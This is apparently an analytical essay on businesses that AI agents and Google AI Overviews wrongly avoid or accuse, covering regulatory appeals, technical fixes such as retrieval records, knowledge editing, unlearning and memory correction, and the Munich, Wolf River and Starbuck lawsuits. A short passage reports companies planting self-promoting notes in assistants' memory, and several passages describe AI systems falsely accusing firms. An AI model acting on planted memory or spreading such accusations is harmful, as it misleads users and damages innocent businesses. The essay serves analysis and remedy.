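Suppose AI Mode starts leaving a British Northgate out of its answers because it confuses the shop with the fined company. No one at Google has acted against the shop, so the owner can't ask for reconsideration. The site is still in the index, so the outside appeal isn't available either. The owner could send feedback if a change to the ranking rules had caused the problem. But the CMA's notes exclude feedback that concerns only one publisher's position relative to another, so Northgate's complaint might not count towards the 50.

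Hundreds of other firms might suffer from the same flaw in AI Mode, but each would be harmed by a different mix-up and none would know about the others. They would have only about six weeks to notice the loss, work out that a change at Google had caused it and complain. According to the CMA's *Proposed Fair Ranking CR roundtable summary*, a publisher asked what would happen if a new policy took time to affect a business. The final rule helps by counting the time from when the rollout is complete, but a shop whose sales vary with the season could still miss the deadline.

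Google opposed a general right to complain in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026). It objected that it might have to log every complaint about a change in ranking, even from a publisher that had slipped from second place to sixth. Every ranking puts one site above another, so there would be almost no limit to such complaints. Google also warned that assessing the harm to each complainant would be subjective and would favour the loudest complainants.

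Google saw no evidence that its existing complaints process was failing. In one case the CMA had cited, a publisher sent seven requests about penalties on two sections of its website, and Google lifted the penalty on one section. Google considered the complaint addressed, but the publisher could just as reasonably see the case as a reason to want an outside appeal.

Google was also concerned about manipulation. Its PageRank score treats links from other websites as a sign of quality, so some sites buy links to look better than they are. Google detects bought links using signals it keeps secret, because a site that knew them could avoid detection. An appeals process that forced Google to explain each demotion in detail could reveal those signals.

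Businesses wanted a broader outside appeal. Lovehoney, a sex toy retailer, had urged Google without success to change SafeSearch, a filter that hides explicit results from children and from adults who turn it on. A retailer hidden by SafeSearch can't use the outside appeal because the filter doesn't remove its site from the index. Lovehoney Group's *CMA Consultation* (2026) calls for an outside appeal in every unresolved complaint, including those about demotion, filtering and decisions by algorithms. Lovehoney wants an appeal body that is independent of Google, can make decisions that bind it, and doesn't deter small firms with high fees or unsuitable deadlines.

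DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, asked for a reply within 14 days, detailed reasons with evidence, and an independent adjudicator for anyone still dissatisfied. At the very least, it wanted the appeal to cover publishers whose sites had been partly removed from the index. It said a Google policy against sites that exploit their reputation had forced the *Daily Mail* to remove articles with discount codes, cutting its income from them to zero. Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, complained that the scheme lacked due process for affected businesses.

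The CMA kept the limit and called it "effective and proportionate". Its published reasons don't explain why a business demoted by an algorithm needs an outside appeal less than one removed by an employee. The loss to the business can be the same, and the algorithm may have made a mistake that an employee would have noticed.

Google is right that an outside body could not sensibly decide whether a shop deserves second place or sixth. Northgate, however, would be asking only whether it is the company that paid the fine, which can be checked in a public record without revealing how Google detects bought links. Google came close to accepting this distinction in its response, when it suggested that any assessment of harm should focus on inadvertent effects, such as an algorithm wrongly classifying a site as spam. Confusing two companies is a similar error. Limiting appeals to factual mistakes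 about a business would therefore avoid most of the complaints that Google feared.

### Which of these laws reach a shopping agent

An agent such as Meta's Muse can buy a bicycle from Northgate's website without any agreement between Meta and the shop. Jan-Frederick Göhsl explains in *ProMarket* that this may put such agents outside two EU laws. The P2B Regulation covers "online intermediation services", which by definition have a contract with the business as well as the consumer. The Digital Markets Act uses the same definition.

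Northgate would have a better claim if it had accepted an operator's terms to sell through the agent, because it would then have the contract it lacks. But most agent orders go through shops' own pages, where a shop does not have to agree to anything with the operator.

An agent might instead count as a search engine if it answers questions by searching the web. Göhsl thinks a system that generates answers without referring to online sources may fall outside that definition too. An agent that fetched the *Harbour Gazette* report and linked to it would come closer to meeting it. Even if the agent did count as a search engine, the P2B Regulation would give Northgate a description of the main ranking factors and a right to inspect third-party notifications, but no appeal.

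Göhsl sees a chance to fix this in the proposed repeal of the regulation from which the Digital Markets Act takes its definitions. The EU would have to write new definitions and could include agents in them. However, the Commission's proposal would keep both current definitions until the end of 2032, so legislators could put off the task for years.

Designating ChatGPT as a "very large" search engine under the Digital Services Act would not give Northgate an appeal, because Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms and not to search engines. It would require OpenAI to assess risks to society and pay for audits. The Commission can designate a search engine that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to September 2025. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it,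 and had not made ChatGPT subject to the Digital Markets Act either.

The UK requirement applies only to agents inside Google Search. In May 2026 Google announced that it would build AI agents into Search, and the CMA expects its rules to apply to such additions. Those rules concern how Google ranks and presents results, so they might not cover a false statement about Northgate in an agent's answer. The requirement does not cover Muse or ChatGPT because the CMA's designation concerns only Google.

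| Law | Business on a marketplace | Business in search results | Business avoided by an agent that reads the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2B Regulation | Reasons, complaint and mediation | Main ranking factors and a right to inspect third-party notifications | Probably nothing without a contract |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Complaint and outside appeal | Nothing | Nothing, unless the agent's operator also publishes listings that shops supply |
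| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(12) | Nothing | Fair access and a dispute mechanism, if the search engine is a gatekeeper's | Nothing, unless the Commission designates the agent as a search engine |
| UK Fair Ranking requirement | Nothing | Google only, with an outside appeal against manual exclusion | Nothing, unless the agent is part of Google Search |

### Designing an outside appeal for agents

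A new appeals process for businesses that agents avoid could borrow from these schemes and from the process for resolving disputes over web addresses. When someone registers a company's trademark as a .com address in bad faith, the company can complain to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) or a similar body. WIPO appoints an expert, charges at least $1,500 and usually reaches a decision in about two months. The registrar, the firm through which the address was registered, must then carry out the decision unless the loser goes to court within ten business days.

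| Scheme | Independence | Fee for the business | Deadline | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2B mediation | The platform names the mediators, who must be impartial | A share of the cost | None fixed | Only if both sides agree |
| Digital Services Act body | A national regulator certifies it, and the complainant chooses it | Free or nominal | 90 days, up to 180 | None |
| Dispute mechanism under the Digital Markets Act | The gatekeeper provides it, though the preamble calls for independence | Free, according to the preamble | None fixed | Not specified |
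| Lovehoney's proposal for Google | Independent of Google | Not disproportionate | Neither too long nor too short | Binding on Google |
| WIPO web address dispute | WIPO appoints the expert | At least $1,500 | About two months in practice | Binding unless the loser sues |

An appeal body's independence depends partly on who chooses it. A mediator named by the platform may have an incentive to favour the platform in order to be named again. Under the Digital Services Act, complainants choose the body and platforms pay most of the fees, so a body that often rules for complainants could attract more paid work. A regulator could remove both incentives by certifying several bodies for agent disputes and assigning cases to them in turn.

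The fee and the binding force together decide whether an appeal is worth making. If $p$ is the chance that the business wins, $c$ the chance that the operator then complies and $V$ the profit the business would otherwise lose, an appeal is worthwhile when

$$p\,c\,V > F,$$

where $F$ is the fee plus the value of the owner's time. Northgate loses $45,000 a year in profit through operator A. With a 90% chance of winning and a 50% chance that A would obey a decision that didn't bind it, the appeal is worth $20,250, so the owner would gladly pay WIPO's $1,500. A shop that loses 12 orders a year to a similar mistake loses only $900 in profit. Its appeal would be worth $405, and even a binding decision would raise that to just $810. Small shops therefore need an appeal that costs them little or nothing, with operators paying for the body.

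Deadlines should vary with the dispute. Northgate loses $125 a day through A, so the 90 days the Digital Services Act allows would cost it $11,250. An appeal body could compare two company registrations within ten business days, in which time Northgate would lose about $1,750. The body might need the full 90 days to investigate a former mechanic's claim that a shop sells stolen bicycles. In a case as clear as Northgate's, the body should be able to make the operator suspend the avoidance until it rules.

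A decision should bind the operator on the allegation but not on how its agent ranks the business. The body could forbid A's agent to treat the fine as Northgate's, but it could not make the agent recommend Northgate's bicycles, which A could still rank low for price or delivery. Either side could take the case to court.

To keep the number of cases manageable, the body should accept a case only if the business disputes a specific allegation and the operator has rejected its complaint or failed to answer it within 14 business days. Northgate could not appeal over requests it loses for ordinary reasons, but it could appeal over the mistake about the fine, even though an algorithm made the mistake and no employee decided to avoid the shop.

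If a decision bound only A, Northgate would still lose $3,750 a month through B and C. The body should therefore send its findings to the shared registry of corrections, if one exists, so that other operators can check their own agents without a new appeal.

Operators could agree by contract to outside appeals, without waiting for a law. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates web addresses, contractually requires the firms that register .com addresses to accept its scheme for resolving disputes over them. No organisation has similar power over shopping agents. Shopify could perhaps require operators to accept appeals before their agents may use its checkout, but an agent that buys through a shop's ordinary web pages could avoid this condition.

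## Correcting false allegations in model outputs and agent memory

If operator A's reviewers or an outside body decide in Northgate's favour, its orders will not return until someone removes the mistake from the places where agents find it. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that an agent can draw on the same information through its model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its stored memory and tools such as web search. Removing a claim from one of these does not remove it from the others. A false allegation can also appear on the pages that the tools read and in lists that operators share. The table shows who can correct each place, with rough estimates of how long it takes.

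| Where the allegation sits | Who can correct it | How | Likely time | How it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source page | The publisher | Amend the page or add a clarifying line | Days, if the publisher agrees | Other sites keep copies of the old text |
| Search index or cache | The search company or operator | Fetch the page again | Hours to weeks | The agent finds an uncorrected copy |
| Answer composed from several pages | The operator | Block the claim or add a verified record | Hours to days | The agent reads different pages or words the claim differently |
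| Model weights | The model developer | Edit, unlearn or retrain | Days to months | Compression, a web search or the next training run restores it |
| One user's agent memory | The user or the operator | Delete or replace the note | Minutes if the user finds it, about a day through a feed | A conclusion based on the note remains, or the agent repeats its search |
| Shared list | Whoever maintains it | Withdraw the entry and alert everyone who copied it | Days | An operator restores an old copy |

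### Source pages, caches and shared lists

If the *Harbour Gazette* added a line saying that Northgate Cycle Company has no connection with Northgate Cycles, every agent that read the page would see the distinction, including agents that people run at home.

The new line would not appear in copies of the report on other sites. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) searched a large collection of web pages for 1,764 errors that the EU had officially corrected in its laws. At least 124 still appeared, 113 of them on sites outside the EU's own. A local newspaper's clarification is unlikely to lead to more copies being corrected than an official correction does.

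A search engine may also keep an old copy of the *Gazette*'s page until it next visits the page. An operator's cache causes the same delay, which A can end by deleting the saved copy. If A saved only a summary of the report, A has to delete the summary, because fetching the page again won't change it.

Operators may have copied a shared list, so whoever maintains it must tell all of them to delete the false entry. The maintainer should also keep a permanent record of the withdrawal in case an operator later restores its list from a backup. No one should reinstate the entry without new evidence.

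### Blocking the claim in answers

The model generated the false claim about Northgate itself, so there may be no published sentence to delete. Within hours, A can still install a filter that checks each answer and removes any statement linking the shop to the fine.

The filter would protect Northgate's reputation but might not restore its sales. The agent could still read the report and drop the shop from its shortlist without mentioning the fine. Some users could see and question the original accusation, but they would not see this exclusion. A narrow filter would also miss a rewording such as "a shop with a history of turning people away", while a broad one might block the true statement that Northgate was not the company involved.

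Companies may overstate what such a filter does. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that researchers often use "unlearning" for methods that only suppress an answer. They would reserve the word for removing the influence of specified training data, so that the model behaves roughly as if the developer had retrained it without that data. If A wrote that its agent had "forgotten" the claim, Northgate should ask whether A had removed the claim or only hidden it.

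### Adding a verified record

A better option is to give the agent the correct facts when it needs them. A could store a record stating that Northgate Cycles and Northgate Cycle Company are different firms, with both registration numbers. Whenever the agent fetched the report of the fine while considering Northgate, A's software would include this record with the report. The correction would take effect immediately, without changing the model.

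This works only if the model relies on the record over what it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two studies in which models were given text that contradicted their training. In the 2021 study, models kept to their learned answer 47% of the time, while in the 2024 study they followed the text 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. The earlier study had swapped a name in an existing passage, while the later one used fluent passages written to support the new answer. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that models fell back on learned knowledge more often when a passage was less plausible. A record that names both companies and cites the regulator should therefore work better than a bare statement that Northgate did nothing wrong.

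An agent would mainly have to choose between Northgate's record and another retrieved text, the *Gazette*'s report. Gracia tested a similar choice by showing five models the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages and asking which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. When each version carried a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time.

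When a model had previously given the wrong version from memory, labels also helped, raising the share of cases in which it chose the correction from 48% to 91%. Gracia's test was easy because the labels almost revealed the answer and the models had nothing else to read, whereas a shopping agent has to notice the record among prices and reviews. But a date and the word "correction" are easy to add, so A should include both, along with a link to the report that the record clarifies.

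The record helps only if A's software recognises the report. The software might miss a copy under a different headline, and agents from B and C would not have the record unless A shared it.

### Editing the model's weights

Northgate's audit suggested that the mistake is not in the model's weights, so the developer has no reason to change them for the shop. Correction may be harder for another business if the model learned a false allegation from years of bad press.

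Knowledge editing changes a small part of a model's weights so that it answers a particular question differently. Researchers often reported near-perfect results, but many of their tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) used more realistic conditions and made up to 1,000 edits one after another. The edited models then gave the new answer 40.5% of the time with one method and 9.3% of the time on average with the others.

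*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) compared editing a model's weights with a simple system that stored each correction as text and retrieved it when relevant. On a small reasoning model, after many edits, the best editing method produced the new answer 46% of the time, against 90% for retrieval. On questions that required reasoning from the new fact, editing scored about 8% and retrieval 45%. A shopping agent needs this kind of reasoning to get from "Northgate did not pay the fine" to "there is no reason to drop Northgate".

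An edit can also fail when the agent reads the old claim again. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, asked models to choose between old and new answers. After the most successful edits, the model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time, but only 5.9% after reading a passage that restated the old one. An unedited model chose the new answer 88.5% of the time after reading a passage that supported it, so showing the model good evidence worked better than editing it. Reversing an edit and then restoring it did further damage, and the model then chose the new answer 56.8% of the time.

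Editing a model to correct claims about one business could harm others. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a model, then asked it about facts the edits had not touched. For each question, the model received one correct, one outdated and one misleading document. With a cautious editing method, accuracy fell from 59% to 47%, although the model's score on a standard knowledge test did not change. A developer that resolved 1,000 complaints this way might make its model worse at judging reports about other businesses.

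Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion weights, probably far fewer than the main commercial agents have. Larger models may tolerate edits better, but none of the results gives an operator a reason to prefer editing the model over using a retrieved record.

### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning is meant to remove information, not replace it. For Northgate it would target the wrong thing, because the fine is a true fact about another company and only the link between the two names is false. It also does little to stop an agent from finding the information again by searching. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn facts about public figures and scored how much of the correct answers it still produced. The score fell from 57.7 before unlearning to 44.6 after, then rose to 68.6 when the model could use tools.

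Chen and colleagues brought that score down to 47.5 by training the model not to look for the forgotten facts. This may suit private information, but a shopping agent trained not to look into companies' fines would serve its users badly. Lin and colleagues found in tests that unlearned models replaced a forgotten fact with an invented one instead of declining to answer, so a business might end up with a new false claim in place of the old one.

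Unlearned information can also return when a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. Compression rounds the weights, often to just 16 possible values each. If those values are 0.02 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.041 to 0.044, both numbers round to 0.04 and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) attributes the problem to this rounding. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) found that compression restored forgotten content even in models that had passed an audit before compression. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to 83% of the forgotten content came back. A developer should therefore test the compressed version that customers use.

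Retraining without the false claim is the most thorough remedy, but it is too expensive to do for a single complaint. The business instead waits for the developer's next model, which may be months away and may learn the claim again. Gracia examined a legal dataset used for training and found that 1,989 of 2,082 corrected errors still appeared in their original form. A scientific dataset contained about 12,200 retracted papers, 79% of them with no mention of the retraction. Gracia could not show that models' wrong answers came from these datasets.

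This matters to Northgate even though the mistake is not yet in the model's weights. If web pages repeated an agent's false answer, the developer might collect them for its next training run. A should send the correction to the developer before that run, so that the developer can remove or label those pages.

### Correcting an agent's memory

Users can often correct a note themselves. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, lets them view its saved memories and delete them individually. But a parent who doesn't know that an agent is avoiding Northgate has no reason to look. A may be unable to search the parent's notes for the shop's name because they are encrypted, stored on the parent's phone or covered by a promise of privacy.

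A correction feed would avoid the need to search. It is a list of corrections that each agent checks before relying on a stored allegation. The agent would check its notes against the list in the user's account or on their device, so A wouldn't have to read anyone's notes. Alternatively, A could give every stored allegation an expiry date, after which the agent must investigate again before acting on it. The expiry date should not apply to a user's instruction never to buy from a shop.

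Suppose Northgate loses $125 in profit through A each day, $50 of it because of stored notes. Suppose also that A has already corrected retrieval, that agents wrote the notes at a steady rate and that the feed recognises 90% of them immediately. The table shows what the remaining notes would cost Northgate in the following year.

| Rule for stored allegations | Profit lost in the next year |
|---|---|
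| No feed and no expiry | $18,250 |
| Expiry after 90 days | $2,250 |
| Correction feed | $1,825 |
| Correction feed and expiry after 90 days | $225 |

The feed works faster than expiry, but the notes it misses keep causing losses unless they expire. Expiry can also help businesses that never learned of an allegation and so never asked for a correction. If a newspaper withdraws a story about a shop, an agent whose note has expired will find the withdrawal when it searches again. Expiry alone would not help Northgate, because the agent would read the same accurate report, confuse the firms again and write a new note. True warnings also expire, so agents must spend time checking them again.

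How well the feed works depends on whether it recognises the business in a note. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested agent memory on facts that had changed, such as an athlete's team. When every note used the full name, a system that replaced old notes by matching names put the current fact first for 97.2% of questions. When later notes used short forms, such as a surname, this fell to 16.9%. Matching names by similar spelling raised it to 71.4%. But that method would be dangerous for Northgate, since treating two similar names as one caused the original mistake. Notes about a business should instead include its web address or registration number, and the feed should match on those.

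The correction should also replace the old note rather than be stored alongside it. In Murshed's tests, an ordinary memory search returned an outdated fact first 53% of the time. Sorting the two best results by date put the current fact first 92.5% of the time, but the outdated one nearly always remained among the top five, where it could still mislead the model. In one comparison, two systems returned the same first result for every question, yet the model's accuracy differed by 65.6 percentage points because of the other results it received. Marking the old note as invalid may not be enough. Murshed found that Graphiti, a memory system for agents, marks notes this way but by default doesn't check the mark when it retrieves them.

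An agent may also have stored conclusions it drew from the false claim. After reading about the fine, it might save a note that doesn't mention Northgate but says the family should buy its bicycles from another shop. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a simulated supply-chain assistant. When they corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of later questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%.

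An agent can find such conclusions by recording which notes each one rests on and reconsidering it when any of those notes changes. Chae and colleagues had a model record only the notes that materially supported each conclusion. Tracing these records uncovered between 95% and 100% of the outdated conclusions, even though the records left out about half of the later notes with some connection to the corrected fact.

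An agent can't be trusted to spot these conclusions unaided. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when new information makes an old memory out of date. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop suggesting the bicycle. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. A correction that names Northgate would be easier to apply, but the agent might still miss that it no longer had a reason to prefer another shop.

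Agents should act only on corrections from a feed whose entries someone has checked, not on corrections from any web page. Otherwise, dishonest shops would try to plant notes saying that they had been cleared of fraud. Microsoft (2026) reported that over 60 days it had found 31 companies trying to plant notes in assistants' memory that praised their own products or described them as trustworthy. How well this worked varied between assistants and over time.

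### Reporting a mistake to an AI company

Northgate can act before it gets a notice if it sees the false claim in an answer. Google's AI Overviews have a feedback form behind a three-dot menu, according to MarTech's *Time to check your phone numbers in AI Overviews*. A business can also post in Google's help forum, where a volunteer may pass the problem on to staff. But MarTech could not find a formal process for removing a false statement.

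Basic facts about a business are easier to correct than allegations. The software vendor Cloutly says that anyone can use "Suggest an edit" in Google Maps to report that a shop has closed, and that Gemini can draw on Maps for addresses and opening hours. Maps has no similar field for whether a shop once paid a fine.

The companies generally respond by pointing to the source. In help-centre text quoted by Cloutly, OpenAI warns that search results can be outdated or wrong and advises users to check when the cited page was last updated. When Fortune (2026) reported a complaint that AI Overviews show negative, sometimes years-old information about products, Google called the report behind the complaint flawed and said that AI Overviews reflect the content of web sources. This response is reasonable when a page is wrong, because its publisher can correct it, but it doesn't help Northgate, because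 agents are misreading an accurate page.

Smart Business' *What to do when AI gets you wrong*, written by a marketing agency, exaggerates when it tells businesses that there is no form to submit and no correction desk. Google has a form, but it promises no investigation or reply, so it is not a dispute procedure. In a case that reached a court in Munich, Google failed to correct an error after receiving notice of it. Such forms also require an answer that someone can see, so if the agent leaves out Northgate without saying so, the owner has nothing to report.

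Meanwhile, Northgate can make the confusion less likely by publishing its registration number, address and owner on its website, along with a statement that it has no connection to firms with similar names. This would help an agent that visits the site tell the companies apart, without repeating the allegation on another page.

### Checking that the correction has held

One good answer is weak evidence that A has fixed the problem. If the agent still makes the mistake in a share $p$ of requests, the chance that it doesn't appear in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that A can't rule out with 95% confidence:

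$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the mistake doesn't recur in 300 runs, its true rate is below about 1%. A single recurrence would raise this limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no recurrence.

A rate of 1% would cost Northgate little, but it can still matter across all of an operator's recommendations. A's agent handles about 10,000 requests a year that Northgate could satisfy, and in up to 100 of them it might still connect the shop with the fine. If it dropped Northgate each time, the shop would lose about 12 orders and $900 in profit a year, compared with $45,000 before the correction. But an operator whose agent made 10 million recommendations a month and wrongly accused a business in 1% of them would produce 100,000 false accusations each month.

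The runs must also be independent. If A repeated 20 requests 15 times each and the correlation between runs of the same request were 0.1, the 300 runs would provide only as much information as 125 independent ones. A could then rule out only rates above 2.4%. It would do better to write 300 different requests.

The tests should reproduce the conditions in which the mistake arose. A should leave the *Gazette*'s report where the agent can find it and test the same compressed model that its customers use. To test memory, it needs accounts that saved the claim before the correction. If it has only 20 of these, running each one many times adds little, because every run in an account depends on the same saved note. If the mistake recurs in none of the 20 accounts, A can conclude only that the recurrence rate is below about 14%.

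A must also decide what counts as a recurrence. It can search the agent's answers and working notes for any link between Northgate and the fine, but the agent may avoid the shop without recording why. A should therefore also measure how often the agent selects Northgate, which takes about 356 runs with the report available and 356 without it. When A repeats its tests on 11 January, a selection rate of 12% in both conditions and no mention of the fine would be good evidence that the correction has worked.

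The correction may not last, because a new model or a change in search results could bring the mistake back. A should repeat the tests after every major update, and Northgate can make simpler checks of its own. Seer Interactive collected answers about itself every day and compared them with 87 facts, such as its founding year and locations. Northgate would only need to ask the main agents a few questions a week. If an answer mentions the fine again, the owner can send it to A under the original reference number, so that A reopens the case with the evidence it already has.

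## What courts can do about false or silent avoidance

If operator A rejected Northgate's evidence and its agent kept telling shoppers about the fine, Northgate's owner could sue. Companies in Germany and the United States have already sued Google over false accusations in AI Overviews. They had a case because people could read the accusations. A shop that an agent avoids without telling anyone has a much weaker case, and a US operator can also argue that choosing which shops to show is free speech.

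### Two publishers in Munich

The Munich case involved almost the same mistake as Northgate's. A publishing group runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When people typed that name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, the German for "scam". On 20 January 2026 this search produced an AI Overview that began by confirming the suspicion. It accused the shop of luring customers into subscriptions, demanding money they had already paid and changing its name to be harder to trace. The German judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces this overview and another from six days later, which described Verlagshaus24 as "also known as Medienverlag24". The publishers had no connection with the companies these accusations were about. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers.

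On 2 February the publishers' lawyer sent Google a letter, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process a complaint sent to that address, and directed them to a web form. The publishers complained again through the form. On 10 February a search still produced a similar answer. Google asked for more information on 24 February. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, but by then the publishers were seeking an injunction.

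German courts hold a search engine responsible for a page it links to only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation of the law. Google argued that this rule also protected AI Overviews, but Munich Regional Court I (2026) treated the overviews as Google's own statements. The overviews answered the question in new wording, under headings that none of the sources used, and, most importantly, made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The publishers couldn't sue the people who wrote those pages over claims they had never made. Under the search engine rule, the publishers would have had nobody to sue unless the falsehood was obvious.

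The court also thought that Google could check what its software wrote by comparing an overview with its sources, without contacting anyone, whereas a search engine can't investigate every page it links to. The old rule exists because the internet would be unusable without search engines, but people can manage without AI Overviews. Google replied that readers could check the links themselves. But German press law already holds newspapers responsible for front-page headlines because many people read only those. An overview likewise offers a complete answer, with no sign that it may be unreliable.

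Google had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true. It relied on bad customer reviews, but these were unverified complaints about poor service. To show that they had no link to the other companies, the publishers produced an affidavit from the book trade's association. The court classed the charge of "dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects strongly. It still ruled against Google, because the opinion was based on a false connection and expressed an algorithm's result rather than a person's conviction.

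On 28 May the court issued a preliminary injunction. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims, and must pay 80% of the costs. It had argued that the overviews no longer appeared, but the court replied that they could return and that Google had made no binding promise to prevent this. The publishers lost on two points. The court thought the claim that they worked with a certain debt collector was too mild for Google to have to prove, so the publishers had to disprove it, and they had not. The court also found that neither overview accused them of selling subscriptions unethically, although one ended with a warning about a "known scheme" that did so.

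This is a better remedy for a company than data protection law offers. The court confirmed that the publishers could not use the GDPR, but German law gives companies their own right to protect their reputation. A business may have to complain before the operator becomes liable. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court left open whether a duty to check begins only with a complaint, since the publishers had already complained twice.

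*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. No decision from a higher court had been reported by early December. The injunction came 115 days after the publishers' letter, which is quick for a court. Northgate would lose about $14,200 in profit through A in that time.

Four days later, a Berlin court rejected a perfume brand's trademark claim against Google over AI Overviews that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The court reasoned that users would see the text as a summary of search results, not as Google's own advertising. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm article, says the ruling markedly disagrees with Munich's. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), from another firm, argues that the rulings are compatible because the perfume texts stayed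 close to their sources and the Munich texts did not. On that reading, Northgate's case resembles the Munich one, since no source reports that the shop paid a fine.

### Wolf River and Starbuck

In 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts. When asked why, customers said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report. The company tried Google's correction tools without success, then sued in March 2025.

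The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) quotes several versions of the claim. One dated the nonexistent lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. One answer cited four sources, including an announcement from the attorney general and a local news story. Those two were about a real lawsuit against other solar companies and did not mention Wolf River.

The complaint lists $388,000 in cancelled contracts. One customer gave up a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) recounts. Wolf River puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and has estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The listed contracts come to less than 2% of the 2024 losses it claims. Much of the rest would have to come from people who read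 the accusation and never called, and Wolf River will find it hard to prove how many there were.

Google told the *Times* that mistakes can happen with any new technology and that it acted quickly once it learned of this one. But in November 2025, eight months after Wolf River sued, a Google search still produced the claim about the attorney general. Wolf River's chief executive said that rivals had repeated the claim to potential customers.

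Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge found that Google had missed the 30-day deadline and sent the case back to Minnesota state court. No ruling on whether Google is liable has been reported since.

A private business that sues for defamation in the United States generally has to prove that the defendant made a false factual statement about it to someone else, was at least negligent, and harmed it. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, rather than just negligence. The statement must also be believable to the person who received it. In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's case against OpenAI partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false claim hadn't believed it. Wolf River's customers, by contrast, cancelled because they believed what they read.

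An older case shows how US law treats a mistake about a company's identity. In 1976 Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. A Dun & Bradstreet employee had mistaken a former Greenmoss worker's bankruptcy for the company's own. Greenmoss asked who had received the report so that it could reassure them, but Dun & Bradstreet refused to say. A jury awarded Greenmoss $350,000, and in 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court let the award stand. The Court held that a false report on a purely private matter could justify damages without proof of recklessness or specific losses. Northgate might not benefit from this rule, because a fine for racial discrimination is probably a matter of public concern. If so, Northgate would have to prove that the claim was false and what losses it caused.

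The most important recent ruling concerns Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who is suing Google for $15 million and alleges that its chatbot Bard invented accusations of sexual assault against him. Claims Journal reports that on 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss the case. Adams recognised that AI raised new questions but decided the motion under ordinary defamation law. The ruling doesn't establish that Google is liable, because at this stage a judge asks only whether the claim could succeed if the allegations were true.

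Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased its model, and says the chatbot revealed this. Adams would not reject the theory before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The experiments on models' explanations suggest that a chatbot's account of its own design is poor proof, but the exchange of evidence could help any business in this position. If its case got that far, Northgate could demand A's session records and learn how many orders it had lost. It would first need enough facts to make its claim plausible, and a shop that agents silently avoid may not have them.

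### Avoidance without a statement

Suppose A's agent reads about the fine, confuses the two firms and shows the parent three other shops. Everything the parent reads is true. A court could find a false statement about Northgate only by inferring one from its absence from the list. Even for written text, the Munich court held that an implied claim is unlawful only if readers inevitably infer it. A parent who sees three shops may conclude that they are good, but need not conclude that a fourth shop discriminates.

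Defamation requires a person to receive the statement, so if the agent recorded the accusation in its memory and only software reads it, that is probably not enough. If A's staff sent the accusation to operator B for its block list, they would be making a statement to someone, and Northgate could sue if it found out. An accusation that Northgate drew out through its own audit may not count, because US courts often reject claims over a statement that the claimant invited. Northgate would need a real shopper who had read the accusation.

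Other kinds of claim depend less on a statement, but each has its own obstacle.

| Claim | What the business must show | If the agent warns a shopper | If the agent silently drops the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement about it to someone else, and usually fault | Strong | Nothing to sue over |
| Trade libel | A knowing or reckless falsehood about its goods or business, and specific lost sales | Possible once the operator has seen proof | Nothing to sue over |
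| Interference with business | Intentional and improper disruption of a contract or likely sale | Possible once the operator has seen proof | Weak |
| False advertising | A misleading advertisement that cost it sales | Weak, because advice isn't usually advertising | Possible if the operator advertises a complete search |
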